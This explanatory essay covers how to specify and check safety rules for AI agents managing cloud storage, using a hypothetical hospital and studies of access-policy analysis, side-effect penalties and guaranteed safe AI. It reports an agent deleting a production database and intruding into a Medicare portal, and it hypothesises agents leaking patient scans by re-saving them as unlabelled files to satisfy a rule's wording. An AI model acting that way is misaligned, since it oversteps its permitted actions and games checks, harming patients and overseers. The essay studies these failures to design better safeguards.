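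Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental limits, not just practical ones. One argument is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But comparing two AWS policies is at least as hard in the worst case, and Zelkova still answers nearly all real questions in a fraction of a second. The lack of a formula for H seems a more serious obstacle than NP-completeness.

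### Rules that users don't have to write

Amazon's engineers concluded that end users won't write specifications. A provider can instead write one general rule and apply it to every customer, as AWS does with its definition of public access. Customers then don't have to write anything, but the same rule has to suit both a bank's private archive and a hospital's public brochures.

AWS's IAM Access Analyzer instead summarises a policy in a few findings, and a person decides whether each one is intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes this as changing the question from "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?".

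Suppose a policy allows requests from private networks A and B, and also any request from organisation 2. It denies requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The program collects the values that the policy mentions and adds "any other" to each list, which gives nine combinations:

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
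| Network B | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Any other network | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

Reporting each allowed cell separately would give five findings. To shorten the list, the program starts with the broadest description and narrows it only where necessary. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows a request that fits that description but none of the narrower ones.

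1. "Any network, any organisation" fails this test, because the policy refuses requests from other networks and other organisations. The program tries four narrower descriptions.
2. "Network A" passes, because the policy allows requests from network A whatever the organisation. "Organisation 2" passes because the policy allows its requests from other networks. "Network B" and "organisation 1" fail.
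3. The only remaining combination not covered by a finding is "network B and organisation 1", which passes.

Six queries produce three findings. Every request that the policy allows falls under at least one of them, so a person who accepts all three has not overlooked any allowed request. However, the findings can overstate access. For example, the finding "Organisation 2" includes that organisation's requests from network B, which the policy refuses.

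The researchers tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies from a random sample of 1,387 in use. It took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on all but one policy, which took 2,267. They compared the number of findings with the number of possible ones, but didn't measure whether people recognise unintended findings.

For the hospital, one finding would be "anyone may read exports/*". Staff would archive it as intended, because the brochures are in that folder. When the agent later copies scan-17 into the folder, the policy stays the same and no new finding appears. The summary also covers only access, so it wouldn't have shown the loss of Lemkin's database. Such a summary lets people recognise a bad state they never thought to forbid, but only in the part of the state the provider chose to summarise.

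### Permitting only declared differences

Instead of listing what must not happen, the hospital could list what a task may change and refuse everything else. Let Δ(s, s′) be the set of differences between the present state and the resulting one, and D the set of differences that a person has approved for the task. The check allows a change only if

Δ(s, s′) ⊆ D.

In a freeze, D is empty. If a program had enforced this rule on the production database, it would have blocked the Replit agent's commands without having to classify deletion as worse than any other change.

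The differences should include facts that the check works out from the settings, such as who can read each file. Suppose the task is to put the spring brochure online, and staff have declared that exports/spring.pdf will exist and that anyone may read it. The check would then treat possible differences as follows:

| Difference in the resulting state | Verdict | Comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can read exports/spring.pdf | Allow | Declared |
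| Anyone can read exports/scan-17 | Refuse | Prevents the leak |
| exports/winter.pdf no longer exists | Refuse | Right, if staff still want it |
| Anyone can read exports/spring-preview.png | Refuse | False block |
| The website's list of brochures has a new line | Refuse | False block |
| The upload log has a new entry | Refuse | False block |

The check stops the leak even if nobody has labelled the scan or written a rule about patients, but it also stops three harmless differences. The log entry comes with every upload, so if staff forget to declare it, the agent can't upload anything.

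Staff can reduce the false blocks by declaring patterns. "New log entries" is a safe pattern, but "any new public file in exports/" lets scan-17 through. The agent could save time by writing the declaration, but it might include the harmful difference, and a hurried reviewer might approve it. LeanGuard's read-only test shows how much ordinary work can fail when permissions are too narrow.

This method works best for routine tasks that make the same few changes each time. It works badly when the point of the task is to find out what needs changing, as in repairing a failed service.

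### Inferring rules from past states

A program can also propose invariants by looking for facts that were true in every recorded state. Software engineers have applied this idea to programs since the 1990s. For example, the research tool Daikon runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run.

Suppose the hospital gives such a program 90 daily snapshots of its storage:

| Candidate rule | Snapshots in which it held | Effect of adopting or dropping it |
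| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous requests can't read scans/ | 90 | Adopted: protects the scans |
| exports/ is private | 90 | Adopted: blocks the website work |
| A former supplier's account can read billing/ | 90 | Adopted: blocks the removal of that access |
| No sensitive file is public | 0 | Dropped: one old file was public all along |

The third rule turns an oversight into a requirement. The program discards the fourth rule, which the hospital needs most, because the hospital has been breaking it.

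More snapshots wouldn't solve this, because a fact can be very stable without being desirable. If the 90 snapshots were independent, we could be 95% confident that a fact that held in all of them would fail in at most about 3% of similar snapshots, but daily snapshots of the same bucket are far from independent.

Dalrymple and colleagues raise a related problem for programs that learn human preferences from data. In most cases, several sets of preferences fit the data equally well, even if the data is unlimited. For example, if an exports/ folder has been private for 90 days, people may want it to stay private, or nobody may have had a reason to publish it. Many such learning methods are also very sensitive to their assumptions about how the data arose, and people usually can't interpret the learned result.

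The proposals are more useful as questions for staff. A person would accept the first rule in the table and reject the next two. Counting files instead of snapshots would help with the fourth. If 9,999 of 10,000 sensitive files are private, the program can propose the rule that sensitive files must be private and list the one exception, which may be its most valuable finding.

### Letting a language model draft the rules

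Someone who knows what to forbid may not know how to write it in Rego. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a plain-English request into a Rego rule. A language model looks up documentation, drafts the rule and runs OPA's syntax check. An outside expert, or a stand-in for one, then accepts or rejects the rule based on its meaning. If a Terraform configuration violates the rule, the model tries to repair the configuration.

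Romeo and colleagues tested three models with five requests of increasing difficulty, all on the same Terraform configuration. These are the numbers of correct rules:

| Model | Model alone | With documentation | With documentation and tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

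All the failures were syntax errors or cases of getting stuck during correction. Every rule that passed the syntax check had the intended meaning. GPT-4o had more trouble with repair and changed only one of the three configurations that needed repair.

Five requests are too few to estimate reliability well, since even a system that gets only 55% of rules right would get all five right about one time in twenty. The results with tools also include the expert's feedback, so they don't show how well the system would work unsupervised. Romeo and colleagues leave automatic checking of a rule's meaning to future work and expect it to be difficult.

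In the paper's own example, the request is to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores. The model's rule reads each machine's core count from the plan's "planned_values" section and reports any count other than four. The rule works for the single machine in the example, but it would pass a machine whose core count is still unknown, just as the hospital's first Rego rule passed an unknown bucket policy. It also searches only the top level of the configuration, so it misses a machine declared inside a module. An expert who compared the rule with the request might easily approve the rule despite these flaws.

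The newer systems described earlier, LeanGuard and Sterling's Agentic Redux, still rely on people to define what the rules mean. Better models will presumably make fewer errors in Rego, but the hospital will still have to specify what it wants.

A model can make asking staff more efficient. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two candidates differ. Suppose one draft forbids anonymous requests to read a scan, and another forbids requests from anyone outside the hospital. A solver can find a request that only the first draft permits, such as a stranger reading scan-17 from a named account. Staff can judge that request without reading any Rego. This helps them choose between drafts, but it won't reveal a harm that every draft omits.

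### Penalising side effects in general

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by giving agents a general incentive to leave the world as it is. Their early work used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward, and subtracted a penalty for side effects from that reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making other states harder to reach. If s is the present state and b is the state the system would have been in if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is

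d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all states x in the set S. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once).

Suppose a system's state is defined by whether exports/ is public and whether the patient database exists. The agent can initially reach all four possible states, and each reachable state counts as 1. If it deletes the database and there is no backup, it can no longer reach the two states in which the database exists, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Publishing exports/ incurs no penalty, because the agent can make the folder private again.

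The first result didn't require a rule about databases. The second shows a weakness, since publishing a folder of scans would also incur no penalty. An outsider who has downloaded a scan keeps it, but the state doesn't include this fact, so the penalty can't reflect it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which need not be goals that anyone cares about. The penalty for action a in state s is

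Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ measures how well the agent could still achieve goal i after the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to find patient records and the other is to publish pages. Deleting the database lowers the first score from 1 to 0, for a penalty of 1. If the agent gains administrator rights and thereby raises the second score from 0.6 to 0.9, the penalty is 0.3. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalise new rights in this way.

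Both groups published further work in 2020. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied their method to a larger simulated game and found that a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They showed that this reward can give the agent an incentive to interfere with other people's irreversible actions, and removed that incentive by comparing against a baseline policy.

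These experiments are several years old and used simulated worlds with known rules. In a cloud account, nobody can list all the states or compute how easily an agent could reach each one. Some useful actions are also irreversible, such as paying an invoice or deleting records that a hospital must erase by law. A low threshold would block them, but a high one might allow a serious loss that affects few of the counted states.

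The preference for reversible actions carries over most easily, and STRATUS already applies it. This preference doesn't require a measure over all possible states, but an engineer has to know which actions the system can undo.

### Satisfying the wording and defeating the purpose

A rule usually forbids something easy to measure rather than the harm itself. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it when a system optimises against the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

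Suppose the hospital asks an agent to get some scans to a research partner as fast as possible. The invariant is that no file labelled sensitive is publicly readable.

| Method | Time | Verdict | Patients' privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the scans to exports/ | 1 minute | Refuse | Lost |
| Save the images as new, unlabelled files in exports/ | 2 minutes | Allow | Lost |
| Ask staff to arrange a private transfer | 2 days | Allow | Kept |

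An agent that picks the fastest permitted method picks the second one, even if it doesn't intend to evade the rule. The same process could lead an agent to remove a label or upgrade a ticket before cancelling it.

How well an agent searches therefore affects how much a gap in the rules matters. If one of 100 permitted methods is harmful, an agent that chooses at random picks it 1% of the time, but an agent that always finds the fastest method picks the harmful one every time if that one is fastest. Harmful methods are often fast because they skip a step meant to protect someone. A rule that worked well with a weak agent may fail with a stronger one, even though neither the rule nor the system has changed.

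The hospital can close this gap by making new files inherit the label of the files they came from. It can also change the task. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Similarly, "deliver the scans by Friday" gives the agent less reason to look for a shortcut than "as fast as possible". Naming the approved transfer method would be more reliable than either wording.

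### The argument over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal checks far beyond permissions and storage. They propose a world model that predicts what an AI system's outputs will do, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds or bounds the probability that it fails. The world model corresponds to T, and the specification to I.

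"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context). The hospital's invariants are at level 3 because they are hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. If a trained classifier decides what counts as "sensitive", the rule is closer to level 4.

Their case for this approach starts from the limits of testing. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a world model at least states them openly. The model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that passes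 verification satisfies the specification over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. An agent that makes thousands of changes needs a very accurate model or frequent comparisons with the live state.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. For example, engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used formal verification on the lander's software, but the proof covered errors in the code, not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

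Another objection is that a proof about people would need a great deal of information. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and predicting what a new virus does to a human body would take vastly more simulation. Dickson also expects that AI won't help enough with such simulations until it is too late. He points out, too, that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

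These objections are weaker for access policies than for viruses. A policy is already a set of symbols, and the storage service uses them to decide who gets access. The last objection still applies in part, because drift can make the live system differ from the one the check examined.

One critic replied that Dickson's post attacks a more ambitious proposal than Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. This correction is fair, but the safeguard again depends on a list, and a synthesiser that can't make any pathogen on the list may still make one that nobody has described.

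Dickson also criticises a joint proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of its specific points but draws a different conclusion. He argues that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable, and he expects AI to make the proofs much easier to produce. An untrusted AI could then submit a design with a proof, which a small trusted program would check. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives an early example, which the speaker calls a toy example. Researchers turned a trained network for adding numbers into Python code and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

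Making proofs easier doesn't help if nobody can write the specification. In another reply in the same discussion, the writer accepts that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but asks how one would specify that it never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. The specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world could go wrong.

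The intrusion at the Medicare portal was a harm of this kind, since the agent got in through a flaw in software that its operator didn't control. Omohundro proposes protecting the infrastructure itself by having each owner prove that their system withstands a stated class of attacks. Each owner can write such a specification, but this approach protects only the systems whose owners have completed the proof.
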